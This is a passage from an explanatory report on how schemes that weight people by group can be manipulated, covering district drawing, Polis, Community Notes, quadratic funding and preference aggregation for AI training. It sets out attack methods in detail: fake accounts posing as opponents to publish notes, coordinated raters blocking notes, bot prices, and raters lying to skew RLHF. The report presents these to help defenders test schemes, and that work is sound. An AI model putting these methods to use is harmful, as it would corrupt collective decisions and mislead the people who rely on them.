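| 1 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.01% |

The partition that gives Y three groups is therefore strong evidence of design. But an organiser who favours X can choose a partition in which Y wins nothing, and it will look typical. More generally, a mapmaker with the same software can generate thousands of maps and pick a favourable one that is not quite extreme enough to be an outlier. *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025) raises the question of whether mapmakers can game such tests.

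The result also depends on what counts as neutral and on the data. *Free Elections in the Free State* finds that a plan's performance depends heavily on which past election is used. *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024) recommends comparing the number of districts won, because an outlier on a more elaborate measure is harder to interpret.

One such measure, the efficiency gap, compares how many votes each party wastes on losing candidates or on unnecessarily large victories. It needs no sample of maps, but Benadè and colleagues show that it can favour disproportionate results. In equal districts, a party with 40% of the vote must win 30% of the seats for the gap to be zero, and a party with 25% must win none.

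Groups defined by traits have no natural equivalent of contiguous districts with equal populations. An organiser can still list every reasonable way to define the groups and report the full range of results. In the example with age and religion, readers would see from the range of 29% to 63% that the categories matter more than the vote.

### Letting rivals divide and choose

Two rival parties can also draw boundaries together without a neutral referee, much as two people share a cake when one cuts and the other chooses. Pegden and colleagues propose a procedure called I-cut-you-freeze, in which one party draws a complete map. The other makes one district final, redraws the rest and passes the map back. The parties take turns doing this until every district is final.

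The researchers calculate the result when both parties play perfectly and geography doesn't matter. With many districts, a party with a share α of the vote, up to one half, wins 2α² of the seats, so a party with 40% support wins 32% of them. With ten districts, Y's party wins four seats if it draws first and three if it draws second, according to their exact formula. If one party drew the whole map, Y's party could win from zero to seven seats.

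*Utility Ghost* (2018) argues that going first gives a party a substantial advantage when the number of districts is realistic, and instead proposes that parties take turns assigning small areas to districts. *The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (2024) describes another method, where the parties take turns cutting every remaining area in two.

In an earlier procedure, an independent agent's only role is to find a suitable line to divide the state, and each party then draws all the districts on one side of it. Each party can win at least the average of its best and worst results among maps that respect the line. However, each party draws the districts on its side to suit itself. I-cut-you-freeze was designed to avoid this. Under I-cut-you-freeze, either party can prevent any district from containing more than 2/√n of a chosen community the size of one district, where n is the number of districts.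 With more than 16 districts, that is less than half, so a party could stop the community from forming a majority in any district.

These procedures don't transfer easily to traits, because nobody can change who is young or religious. Landau and Su describe a simpler procedure that does transfer. Each side ranks a list of proposals, and they adopt the proposal whose lower ranking from the two sides is highest. For the five groupings by age and religion, the sides would settle on the grouping that uses all four combinations of the two traits, which gives Y 43%.

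Whoever writes the list can still influence the result. Replacing the religious grouping with one that splits the under-30s into three bands would move the compromise to 55%. The procedure also needs two sides with opposed interests, but many questions put to AI raters divide people in several ways.

### Fixing groups before preferences are known

An organiser who doesn't know how people will vote can't choose boundaries to change the result. It is hard to keep this knowledge from people who draw electoral districts, because past votes predict future ones. Landau and Su mention proposals to ban the use of voting and party registration data in drawing maps, but a mapmaker can often guess people's politics from where they live. A fixed timetable for redrawing helps a little, and would have prevented the mid-decade Texas redraw.

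This defence is often easy to apply when groups are based on traits. An AI developer can publish the categories, how it will handle "other" and the minimum group size before collecting any ratings. Using the same categories for thousands of questions also helps, since a grouping that favours a faction on one question may hurt it on another. The defence works less well when the topic makes the split predictable. For example, anyone choosing age bands for a question about pensions has a good idea of which bands will agree.

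### Rules that need less of a partition

Boundaries affect the result less when each district elects several people. Suppose each of the five groups elects three representatives by ranked voting. A side that supports only its own candidates can secure one seat with more than a quarter of a group's votes, two with more than half and three with more than three quarters. Depending on the boundaries, Y could then win between four and seven of the 15 seats, or 27% to 47%. With one winner per group, the range is 0% to 60%.

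*Combatting Gerrymandering with Ranked Choice Voting* (2021) finds the same pattern in simulated US districts. The scope for gerrymandering peaks at an average of about 1.5 seats per district and then falls quickly as districts elect more members.

Other rules need no groups. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method by Halpern and others that trains several reward models together. For each pair of answers, the share of models that score one higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the 60/40 example, 40% of the models would score Y higher, without anyone having to identify B's members. This works for any trait, recorded or not, but it gives a minority no more weight than its share of the raters.

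### Boundaries that give a minority a voice

Some organisers draw boundaries to protect a minority. If B's members are spread evenly across the five groups, they win none. An organiser who redraws the groups to contain 11, 11, 6, 6 and 6 of them gives B two of the five groups, matching its share of the population. Fewer than 4% of random partitions do this, so a test that flags the rarest 5% of results would flag the protective partition but not the one that leaves B with no groups.

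Such a boundary may not help, even if the organiser means well. An organiser could put 20 members of B in one group and five in each of the others. B would then have one safe group but lose the chance of a second. *The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering* (2023) reports a long dispute over whether US districts where minority voters are the majority have this effect, by packing strong Democratic supporters together and helping Republicans elsewhere.

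The US Supreme Court narrowed the legal basis for such districts in April 2026. About 30% of Louisiana's population is Black, according to NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026). A lower court had found that the state probably needed a second majority-Black district among its six, so the state drew one. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the new map 6–3. It held that the Voting Rights Act entitles minority voters only to the opportunity that other voters get under the state's own permissible criteria, and that the evidence must support a strong inference of intentional racial discrimination.

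Those criteria can include helping a political party, because the Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts can't hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. Challengers therefore have to separate race from party, and any alternative map they offer must serve the state's partisan goals as well as the state's map does. In the majority's view, people could otherwise present partisan complaints as racial ones. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that states can now systematically dilute minority votes without legal consequence, as reported in CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*. A neutral-map test is much weaker if the comparison maps also favour the ruling party, because a partisan map then no longer stands out.

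Protection and manipulation both involve deliberately drawing lines around people who are expected to agree, so intent is a poor way to tell them apart. More useful tests are whether the organiser stated the intended share in advance, whether the result stays close to it, and whether the organiser would apply the same rule to any other group in the same position. If the stated aim is proportional representation, the partition that gives B two groups passes these tests, while the one that gives it three does not.

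The organiser should also check that members of the group want similar things. The majority in *Callais* repeated earlier warnings that assuming people of one race think alike is stereotyping, and a rule that reduces each group to its majority answer likewise treats the group's members as if they think alike.

If the rule allows explicit weights, an organiser who thinks group B should have half the say can state this openly and give B that weight. Drawing the categories to produce the same result hides that 50% weighting from people who might object.

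## Inferring groups from behaviour instead of labels

False claims, membership disputes and boundary drawing all depend on the labels that an organiser gives people. Some designers therefore drop labels and infer groups from how people vote, rate or donate. This prevents people from joining a group just by claiming to belong, and the organiser doesn't have to ask about anyone's religion or politics. But people can still fake membership by acting like members. A false voting record takes longer to produce than a false answer on a form, but it is harder to disprove because no document shows what a person really thinks.

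Most of these schemes reward bridging, which means they give more weight to support from people who usually disagree with each other than to support from people who usually agree. This makes sense for judging whether a statement is accurate, because a shared bias can't explain agreement between opponents. The designer needs a different reason to use this weighting when the question is what people want.

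### Clusters of voters in Polis

Polis is a tool for large online consultations. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The software sorts participants into opinion groups based on their votes.

Polis groups participants using k-means, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains. K-means starts with k centres and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. To choose k, Polis uses the silhouette coefficient, which is high when participants are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster.

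The project that maintains Polis acknowledges that there is no one right way to detect opinion groups, so choosing a method is a form of boundary drawing. The mix of statements also affects the groups. If ten statements are about parking and one is about schools, parking has far more influence on who ends up in which cluster. A faction can therefore change the groups by submitting many statements on the topic that divides people in its favour.

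Polis uses the clusters to find statements with broad support. Its measure, group-informed consensus, multiplies the approval rates of all the groups. If two groups each approve a statement at a rate of 0.9, it scores

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If a third group appears and approves at a rate of 0.1, the score falls to 0.081. A statement that half of each group approves of now ranks higher, because it scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125.

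The third group can be tiny. Polis adds one imaginary vote on each side when it estimates a group's approval rate, so eight accounts that all disagree have an approval rate of 1/10. If the software treats them as a group, eight accounts among 1,000 can veto a statement that nearly everyone else supports. K-means makes this harder because it minimises participants' overall distance from their groups' centres, so a handful of accounts gets its own centre only if its votes are very different from everyone else's.

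A faction also gains when it appears as two clusters instead of one, as it does under the product rule for utilities. Suppose statement P has approval rates of 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B, while Q has 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying each statement's rates puts Q ahead by 0.48 to 0.45. If the software divides A into two clusters with the same views, A's rates are counted twice and P leads by 0.41 to 0.29.

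Raising each group's rate to the power of its share of the participants would fix both problems. Eight hostile accounts among 1,000 would then lower the score only from 0.90 to 0.88. But eight genuine members of a small minority would also lose their veto, which is the reason for multiplying the rates.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says there are several ways to game the tool, many of which would be "trivial to detect" in the data. It omits examples to avoid helping attackers, and it gives no detection rates. It also argues that a large turnout from one camp isn't gaming. The product partly supports this, because extra members don't give a cluster more weight, though they can change where the clusters form.

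### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. Its algorithm places each rater on a scale of viewpoints instead of sorting raters into groups. Meta uses the same core algorithm.

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The model predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

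μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is compared with others. f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's, so their product is positive when the two lean the same way. i_n is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. The system estimates all of these from the ratings, with a penalty on large values. A note generally needs an i_n above 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear publicly.

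If the users' values are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The slope of the line is f_n. If the raters are of average generosity, i_n is the line's height at the neutral viewpoint minus μ.

Suppose 900 raters with a viewpoint of +1 all find a note helpful and 100 raters with a viewpoint of −1 all find it unhelpful. The note's average rating is 0.90, but the line fitted to ratings against viewpoint rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at +1, so its value at a viewpoint of 0 is 0.5. Subtracting μ, which is 0.17 in X's data, gives an i_n of 0.33, which is too low for the note to be shown.

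| Ratings | Average rating | i_n |
|---|---|---|
| 900 helpful at +1, 100 unhelpful at −1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus 17 accounts at +1 that rate it helpful | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus 17 accounts at −1 that rate it helpful | 0.90 | 0.40 |

These figures ignore the penalty, which has little effect with so many ratings. When two camps are equally far from the middle, the model in effect gives them equal weight whatever their size. A few accounts in the smaller camp can therefore change the result, a weakness the model shares with equal group weights. The last row comes to 0.403, just enough to publish the note.

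### Biased and hostile raters

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published code on simulated ratings. Real data can't show how often the algorithm is wrong, because nobody knows how helpful each note is. The researchers therefore set every simulated note's true helpfulness and every rater's true viewpoint, then checked whether the algorithm recovered them. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread unevenly across notes and raters as on X.

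When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and only 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With realistic, sparse ratings, it usually hid more than 40% of the helpful notes, even though all the raters were honest. That share rose above 80% when raters varied a lot in how generous they were. When the notes were strongly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

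The next test added hostile raters, who rated honestly except when a note was good enough to publish. Some of them marked down every such note. Once these raters made up about 12% of the total, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X's filter, which removes raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time, worked well against smaller numbers. Above 12%, the hostile raters changed the final decisions, so their ratings no longer counted as mismatches.

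Other hostile raters coordinated to mark down only helpful notes with a particular slant. When they made up about 20% of raters, they blocked every helpful note with that slant and had almost no effect on other notes. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. To block nine tenths of the targeted notes, attackers had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters. They needed a smaller share when the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

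These tests used a simulation and don't show that anyone has done this on X. The simulated attackers also knew each note's true helpfulness, which real attackers don't. On the other hand, the simulation, like the algorithm, represented everyone's viewpoint on a single scale. Real disagreement is more complicated, and the algorithm might do worse on it.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes on one side. That requires a separate way to judge each note's slant, because the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during an attack.

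### Manufacturing agreement between opponents

An attacker may want to publish a bad note instead of blocking a good one. In theory, bridging makes this difficult, because a thousand supporters with the same viewpoint add little. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studies accounts that pretend to disagree with one another. The model infers an account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so whoever controls those ratings controls the account's apparent viewpoint. Accounts with opposed histories can later support the same note, and the model treats this as agreement between opponents.

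The researchers ran all their tests offline on X's public data up to January 2025, which contained 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They first tested whether an attacker could place accounts at chosen viewpoints without seeing the model's current values, which X publishes only after a delay. Their 100 simulated accounts spread between −0.4 and 0.4, which covers much of the range of real users.

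They then calculated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to cross the 0.40 threshold. X locks the status of notes after two weeks, so they left out older ones.

| Note's score before the attack | Notes needing fewer than ten extra ratings |
|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated unhelpful) | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (everything under the threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

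The lower figures assume viewpoints between −0.4 and 0.4, and the higher ones allow any viewpoint from −1 to 1. The attack therefore threatens mediocre notes, but not notes that raters have clearly rejected. The results may understate the risk, because the researchers added the best single rating at each step instead of searching for the best combination.

They estimate that changing one note with ten ratings costs $30.50. Of this, $30 pays for a month of phone service for ten accounts, because X requires a verified phone number, and 50 cents pays for the time spent rating. Reusing the accounts would spread the cost over several notes but make the accounts easier to detect.

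They also found that an unhelpful rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Suppose all the raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and found the note helpful. If someone at −1 now rates it unhelpful, the line rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at −0.5, and would reach 2 at the neutral viewpoint. The penalty on large values keeps the estimated score well below 2, but the score can still rise. In effect, the model estimates that the note appeals more to people further to the right of the chart, although none of them has rated it.

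The study covers only the core model, and X has other safeguards. One detects accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way. Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A third requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale, but accounts that already pose as opponents can meet this with little extra effort. The static calculation also omits the extra attention a bad note attracts after publication, which may lead honest raters to get it taken down.

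X added another defence because of the research. It asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and now recalculates each note's score from these requested ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the overall one, the note stays hidden. Attackers can't choose which requests they receive. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if 1% of contributors could rate each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. As in a citizens' assembly lottery, an attacker's influence depends on their share of the whole pool, so someone who controlled a tenth of all contributors would still get about a tenth of the requests.

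Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI. This gave them the access to deploy a fix, but also an interest in making the system look secure. X publishes the code and data, which lets anyone check their main results but also helps attackers.

### Why many small donations count for more

Donations are another kind of behaviour that can reveal groups. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a way for a sponsor to add money to projects that many people support. Under quadratic funding, a project that receives donations c_1, c_2 and so on gets a total of

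F = (√c_1 + √c_2 + …)²

One donation of $100 gives (√100)², or $100, so the sponsor adds nothing. A hundred donations of $1 give (100 × 1)², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

This is meant to correct for free riding. A donor who considers only their own benefit gives too little to a project that helps many people. Let u_i′(F) be donor i's benefit from one more dollar of funding. Under the formula, a small increase in c_i raises F by (Σ√c_j)/√c_i times as much, so the donor keeps giving until

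u_i′(F) = √c_i / Σ√c_j

The right-hand sides add up to 1 over all donors, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to everyone combined. This means that funding is at the efficient level.

The result depends on Buterin and colleagues' assumption that the sponsor can tell people apart. A person who divides $100 equally among k accounts gets the project $100 × k, so fake accounts are far more valuable here than in an ordinary vote. Identity checks help, but real people can also collude. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related voting rule in which each voter's support for a project counts as the square root of the tokens they give it. Two voters who favour different projects can each raise their project's support by 41% by giving half their tokens to the other's project.

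The proof also assumes that donors are selfish. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) shows that if donors care about one another, they give more, and the formula raises funding above the efficient level. When the sponsor has a fixed budget, the excess comes out of other projects' funding. This is the other reason to discount connected supporters. Their donations partly reflect the same benefits, which are counted once when the person who receives them donates and again when friends donate for that person's sake.

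### Discounting donors who are linked

Miller and colleagues designed an alternative called connection-oriented quadratic funding for Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods. The ordinary formula adds a subsidy for every pair of donors. Theirs adds one for every pair of groups g and h:

Σ √(D_gh × D_hg)

D_gh is the project's total donations from people who belong to g but not h, with each donation multiplied by the strength of the donor's membership in g. If no donors belong to g alone, or none to h alone, the pair adds nothing. The sum counts each pair in both orders.

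The table shows the subsidy for the hundred donations of $1, if each donor belongs to only one group.

| Groups of donors | Subsidy |
|---|---|
| One group of 100 | $0 |
| Groups of 99 and 1 | $20 |
| Two groups of 50 | $100 |
| Ten groups of 10 | $900 |
| Everyone separate, as in ordinary quadratic funding | $9,900 |

With k equal groups, the subsidy is $100 × (k − 1). A faction therefore gains by looking like as many groups as possible, just as it does when registered groups have equal weight.

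Gitcoin first tried to find groups using public records of events donors had attended and organisations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had such records. It then put donors in the same group only if they had supported exactly the same set of projects. The designers dropped this idea because colluders could make themselves look unrelated by giving tiny amounts to different projects.

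The version that Gitcoin adopted treats each project's donors as a group. A donor's membership in a group grows with the share of their giving that goes to that project. Someone who gives $1 to project P and one cent to Q has only about 1% of their membership in Q's group, so a token donation to another project no longer does much to disguise a donor's main group. Giving $1 to each project would put half their membership in Q's group, but would about double their total spending.

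All of P's donors are in P's group, so only their donations to other projects can distinguish them from one another. An ordinary donor who gives only to P therefore adds nothing to its subsidy.

### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin ran 38 funding rounds after it introduced the new formula in late 2023, and round managers could choose which formula to use. They chose the new one, or a blend of the two, in 32 rounds that distributed about $4 million.

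The researchers interviewed eight volunteer round managers. Six complained that ordinary quadratic funding had been too much of a popularity contest, in which well-marketed projects won. All eight thought the new formula distributed money better. One said it helped reduce fraud, or at least the effect of votes from a single source. Another, who had criticised the old formula as vulnerable to fake accounts, thought the new one made grantees less likely to try to game the system.

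These opinions don't measure fraud. The researchers say they didn't design the formula mainly to stop fake accounts, and Gitcoin had other tools for that. They are also evaluating their own invention, and one worked part-time at Gitcoin during part of the project. Even so, the managers' choices over a year and a half are better evidence than the interviews alone.

One manager described a serious drawback. Experienced donors sometimes watch projects over several rounds and independently conclude that the same ones deserve money, and the formula penalises them for agreeing because it can't distinguish them from a coordinated group. Half the managers also worried that people had less reason to take part, since a new donation no longer guaranteed a larger subsidy.

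The same problem affects real close-knit communities. If 100 villagers each give $1 to repair their well and the formula treats them as one group, the subsidy is zero, although all 100 use the well. Some discount may be fair if they also donate for one another's sake, but its proper size depends on how much they care about each other, which nobody can observe. Blending the two formulas partly fixes this. With equal weights, the villagers would get half of the ordinary subsidy, but so would a faction with 100 fake accounts.

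Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors in five groups. The new formula came closer than the ordinary one to the efficient level of funding when donors cared about others, even if those sympathies didn't follow group lines. The simulation had only one project, no fixed budget and no fake accounts, so it doesn't test the conditions that caused most of the problems at Gitcoin.

### Estimating group shares from comparisons

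Developers who train AI models usually have only comparisons between pairs of answers. Kim and colleagues use these to estimate how many raters like each answer best, and treat raters with the same favourite as a group. Their aim, which they call population-proportional alignment, is for the model to give each answer about as often as raters rank it first.

Random dictatorship, which draws one participant at random, achieves this exactly. A developer could use it by asking everyone for their favourite, but can't in general work out its result from pairwise comparisons.

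Comparisons do set an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is Y prefers it to each of the other answers, so Y's group can't be larger than the share of raters who prefer Y to its toughest rival. Call this limit u_Y. The method gives each answer in proportion to its limit:

share of Y = u_Y / (sum of all the limits)

In the 60/40 example, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the model gives Y 40% of the time. With more answers, the limits usually add up to more than 1 and the shares become approximate. Each group still gets at least its true share divided by that sum.

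The cap that Kim and colleagues place on over-representation has a simple form. If a group's true share of the raters is w, then whatever it reports, its favourite gets at most

g_1 × w + g_2

where g_1 and g_2 add up to 1 and g_1 is above zero. Only a group that includes everyone could then be sure of getting its way every time. Random dictatorship achieves the strictest version, with g_1 = 1 and g_2 = 0. For the new method both are ½, so a group with 40% of the raters can never get more than 70%. The actual limit is often much lower.

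Standard RLHF has no such limit. In one of their examples, 30% of raters rank the answers X, Y, Z, 45% rank them Y, X, Z, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X has the highest Borda score, so a model that only maximises reward always gives X. If the 45% pretend to like X least, Y has the highest score and the model always gives Y.

Nash learning, a newer alternative to RLHF, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in direct comparisons. Before the lie, it also always gives X, because majorities prefer X to both rivals. The lie creates a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so the model has to mix all three.

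| Method | Y's share if everyone is honest | Y's share if the 45% lie |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0% | 100% |
| Nash learning | 0% | 40% |
| Population-proportional method | 36% | 45% |
| Random dictatorship | 45% | 45% |

Nash learning can do much worse than this. In another of the paper's examples, a group with a third of the raters can get its favourite chosen almost every time by lying. Under the population-proportional method, lying gains Y's supporters nine points here and brings them exactly to their true share.

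Fake members still get around the cap by inflating w. If Y's 40 supporters in the 60/40 example add 20 fake accounts, w rises to one half, and so does Y's share of the answers. The method is close to headcount weighting with a varied output. False labels can't affect it because it doesn't use labels, but it also gives a minority no extra weight.

The method also gives too much weight to duplicate answers. Suppose the 60/40 example also contains Y', an exact copy of Y, and raters choose between the two copies at random. Each copy beats X 40% of the time, so each has a limit of 0.4. The limits then add up to 1.4, and the copies together get 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of the answers instead of 40%. A developer should therefore merge near-copies before using the method.

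### How well the method works

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The choices made by RLHF and Nash learning each beat a randomly chosen film in about 78% of comparisons, but both methods gave some groups none of their proportional share. The new method won only 60% of comparisons while giving every group at least 49% of its share.

The setting β lets a developer move between these aims. Raising β shifts the output towards the answers with the highest limits, until the model always gives an answer that beats every rival, if one exists. No method can always choose such an answer and also guarantee every group a share. At β = 1, a group that lied gained 0.09 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning.

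The results with language models were weaker. In a test with ten colours and 1,000 simulated raters, the worst-served group got 9% of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. Two further tests divided the raters 80/20, one by whether they wanted friendly or unfriendly answers and the other by the level of expertise they wanted. With only two groups, each should in theory get exactly its proportional share. The worse-served group got 50% of its share in the friendliness test and 14% in the expertise test, compared with 38% and 13% under DPO.

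Changing β also had a less clear effect in these two tests. The researchers attribute this largely to noise from GPT-4.1, which they used to judge which group each answer suited. They describe the experiments as initial evidence and note that the measure counts only favourites, so a model can score well without accounting for anyone's second choice.

### What pooled comparisons can't reveal

Inference has a more basic limit, which better training can't remove. Kim and colleagues give two populations that produce identical comparisons:

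| | Rankings | Share whose favourite is X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| First population | A third each: X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z; Z, X, Y | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Second population | Two thirds: X, Y, Z; one third: Z, Y, X | 67%, 0%, 33% |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer X to Z, and two thirds prefer Y to Z. Any method that uses only these percentages must treat the two populations alike. The population-proportional method chooses X half of the time and Y and Z a quarter of the time each. In the first population, Y is the favourite of a third of people, so they get less than their share. In the second, Y is still chosen a quarter of the time, although it is nobody's favourite.

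If raters choose X over Y half of the time, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. Collecting more comparisons of this kind makes the percentage more precise but doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

*Position* (2026), a paper on training from pooled preferences, demonstrates this with two simulated groups that have opposite preferences on five attributes. A single model trained on their pooled comparisons learned almost no preference. It predicted the pooled results well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but its error within each group was about eight times as large. A developer who checked only the overall fit would see no problem. The paper proposes that developers disclose which groups their data contains, report results within each group, measure the gap between group and overall error, and show how much their conclusions depend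 on the assumed mix of groups.

Keeping each rater's judgements together can help. In the first population above, a third of raters prefer Y to both X and Z, while in the second nobody does. A developer who asks the same people about both pairs can tell the populations apart. This takes more of each rater's time, since 20 answers make 190 pairs to compare, and a linked record reveals more about the person than isolated judgements. The developer also needs to know reliably which accounts belong to the same person, because someone with several accounts can give each one a consistent set of opinions and appear in the data as a group.

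## Testing a scheme before using it

A reviewer can find many of a scheme's weaknesses with a spreadsheet before anyone votes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the weight formula and the membership rule, including any minimum group size, what happens to people who fit no group, and who can add groups or move people between them.
2. Calculate how much the result changes after one false claim, one fake member, one split and one redrawn boundary.
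3. Estimate what each of these would cost the people who might try it.
4. Find the cheapest way to change the outcome.
5. Repeat the calculations with both sides manipulating.

### Comparing the attacks

The table gives Y's share of the weight in the 60/40 example.

| Manipulation | Headcount | Square root | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 44.9% | 50% |
| B splits into two groups of 20 | 40% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
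| 10 members of B register as A | 40% | 48.2% | 57.1% |
| 30 fake supporters of Y join B | 53.8% | 51.9% | 50% |
| 30 fake supporters of Y join A | 53.8% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| An organiser moves 20 members of B into A | 40% | 50.0% | 62.5% |

We can check the cell where 30 fakes join A under square-root weights. A now has 90 members and a weight of √90, or 9.49. A third of its members support Y, so 3.16 of that weight goes to Y. Adding B's 6.32 brings Y's weight to 9.49 out of 15.81, or 60%.

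The best attack depends on the scheme. Under headcount, only fake members work. Under equal weights, one split helps Y as much as adding 30 fake members to A. Under square-root weights, the 30 fake members help Y more than the split does, but they take more work.

Fakes often do more in the rival group, for the same reason that B's spare members do. If a group has a fixed share w of the total weight and n members, and a share s of them support Y, one more supporter of Y adds

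w × (1 − s)/(n + 1)

In A this is 0.5 × 1/61, or 0.8 percentage points, and in B it is zero. A reviewer can calculate it for every group and check new accounts most carefully in the groups where it is highest.

The calculation in the last row is the same as for 20 false claims, because the groups end up the same whether people lie or an organiser reassigns them. Reassigning people is much easier, though, because the organiser needs no accomplices.

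### The smallest effort that works

The next table shows the smallest number of people, accounts or splits that puts Y ahead of X.

| Manipulation | Headcount | Square root | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of B who register as A | Impossible | 21 | 1 |
| Fakes who join B | 21 | 21 | Impossible |
| Fakes who join A | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Fakes who found a new group | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Splits of B | Impossible | 1 | 1 |

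Equal weights look especially weak here because the honest result is a tie, which one person can break, so a reviewer should also try other thresholds. If Y needed 60% to win, a Y win would take 15 false claims or 15 fake members in A.

Larger attacks aren't always stronger. Under square-root weights, false claims put Y ahead only if between 21 and 29 members of B make them. With 30, B's own weight has shrunk so much that the vote is tied again. A reviewer who tested only 10 and 30 false claims would wrongly conclude that they can't change the winner.

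Details of the membership rule also matter. The minimum group size of 31 that stops B from splitting would also stop three fake members from founding a group. Under square-root weights, the attack needing the fewest fake members would then be adding eight to A.

### Estimating the costs

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what sellers charged, in the year to July 2025, to get a fake account past the text-message check that many websites use. The average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the UK. At the US price, the 21 fakes needed under headcount would cost $5.46, and the eight needed in A under square-root weights would cost $2.08. At the Japanese price, they would cost about $104 and $39.

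These prices are only a starting point. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. Prices also change with demand. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. A reviewer should check prices again shortly before an important vote and add the cost of passing any further identity checks.

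False claims and faked behaviour have no market price, but experiments can measure how hard they are. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 people in Kenya and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Each week the app offered some of them money to change one habit, such as 3 shillings for every text they sent. The more people changed a habit for a given payment, the easier it was to fake. Texts were easier to fake than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Faking was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

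The researchers also used focus groups to look for the easiest ways to fake each habit, much as companies pay hackers to test their systems. An organiser who infers groups from voting records could do the same. Asking experts is cheaper but less accurate. When 177 people with various backgrounds predicted how the Kenyans would respond, the costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, but were too low overall. Expert estimates are therefore more useful for ranking attacks by cost than for estimating how much each would cost.

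### Letting both sides manipulate

An attack that works against honest opponents may fail when they use it too. This table shows Y's share when both factions do the same thing.

| Both factions | Headcount | Square root | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split their own group in two | 40% | 44.9% | 50% |
| Register 10 members in the rival group | 40% | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| Add 30 fakes to the rival group | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.2% |

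Matching splits cancel out, at least until one side splits again. False claims and fakes reduce the protection meant for B. Under headcount, an equal number of fakes helps the smaller side, because 30 extra votes are a proportionally larger gain for a side with 40 than for one with 60. Factions rarely have equal resources, so a reviewer should also test cases where one side has two or three times as many fakes as the other.

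Manipulation can be expensive even when it cancels out. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also work out what happens if everybody can cheat in the example where a $10 reward is split equally among all accounts and each account costs $0.10. With four people, their formula gives 18 or 19 accounts each. All four get equal shares, as they would with one account each, but together they spend about $7.50 of the $10 on accounts.

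### Warning signs and false alarms

Once a scheme is running, its data may contain signs of manipulation. Each sign also has innocent causes, so the organiser needs a test that can distinguish manipulation from those causes.

**Declared shares drift from a reference population.** Recruitment may have changed, or the reference figures may be out of date. A useful test is whether the same drift appears in data where nobody gains from it.

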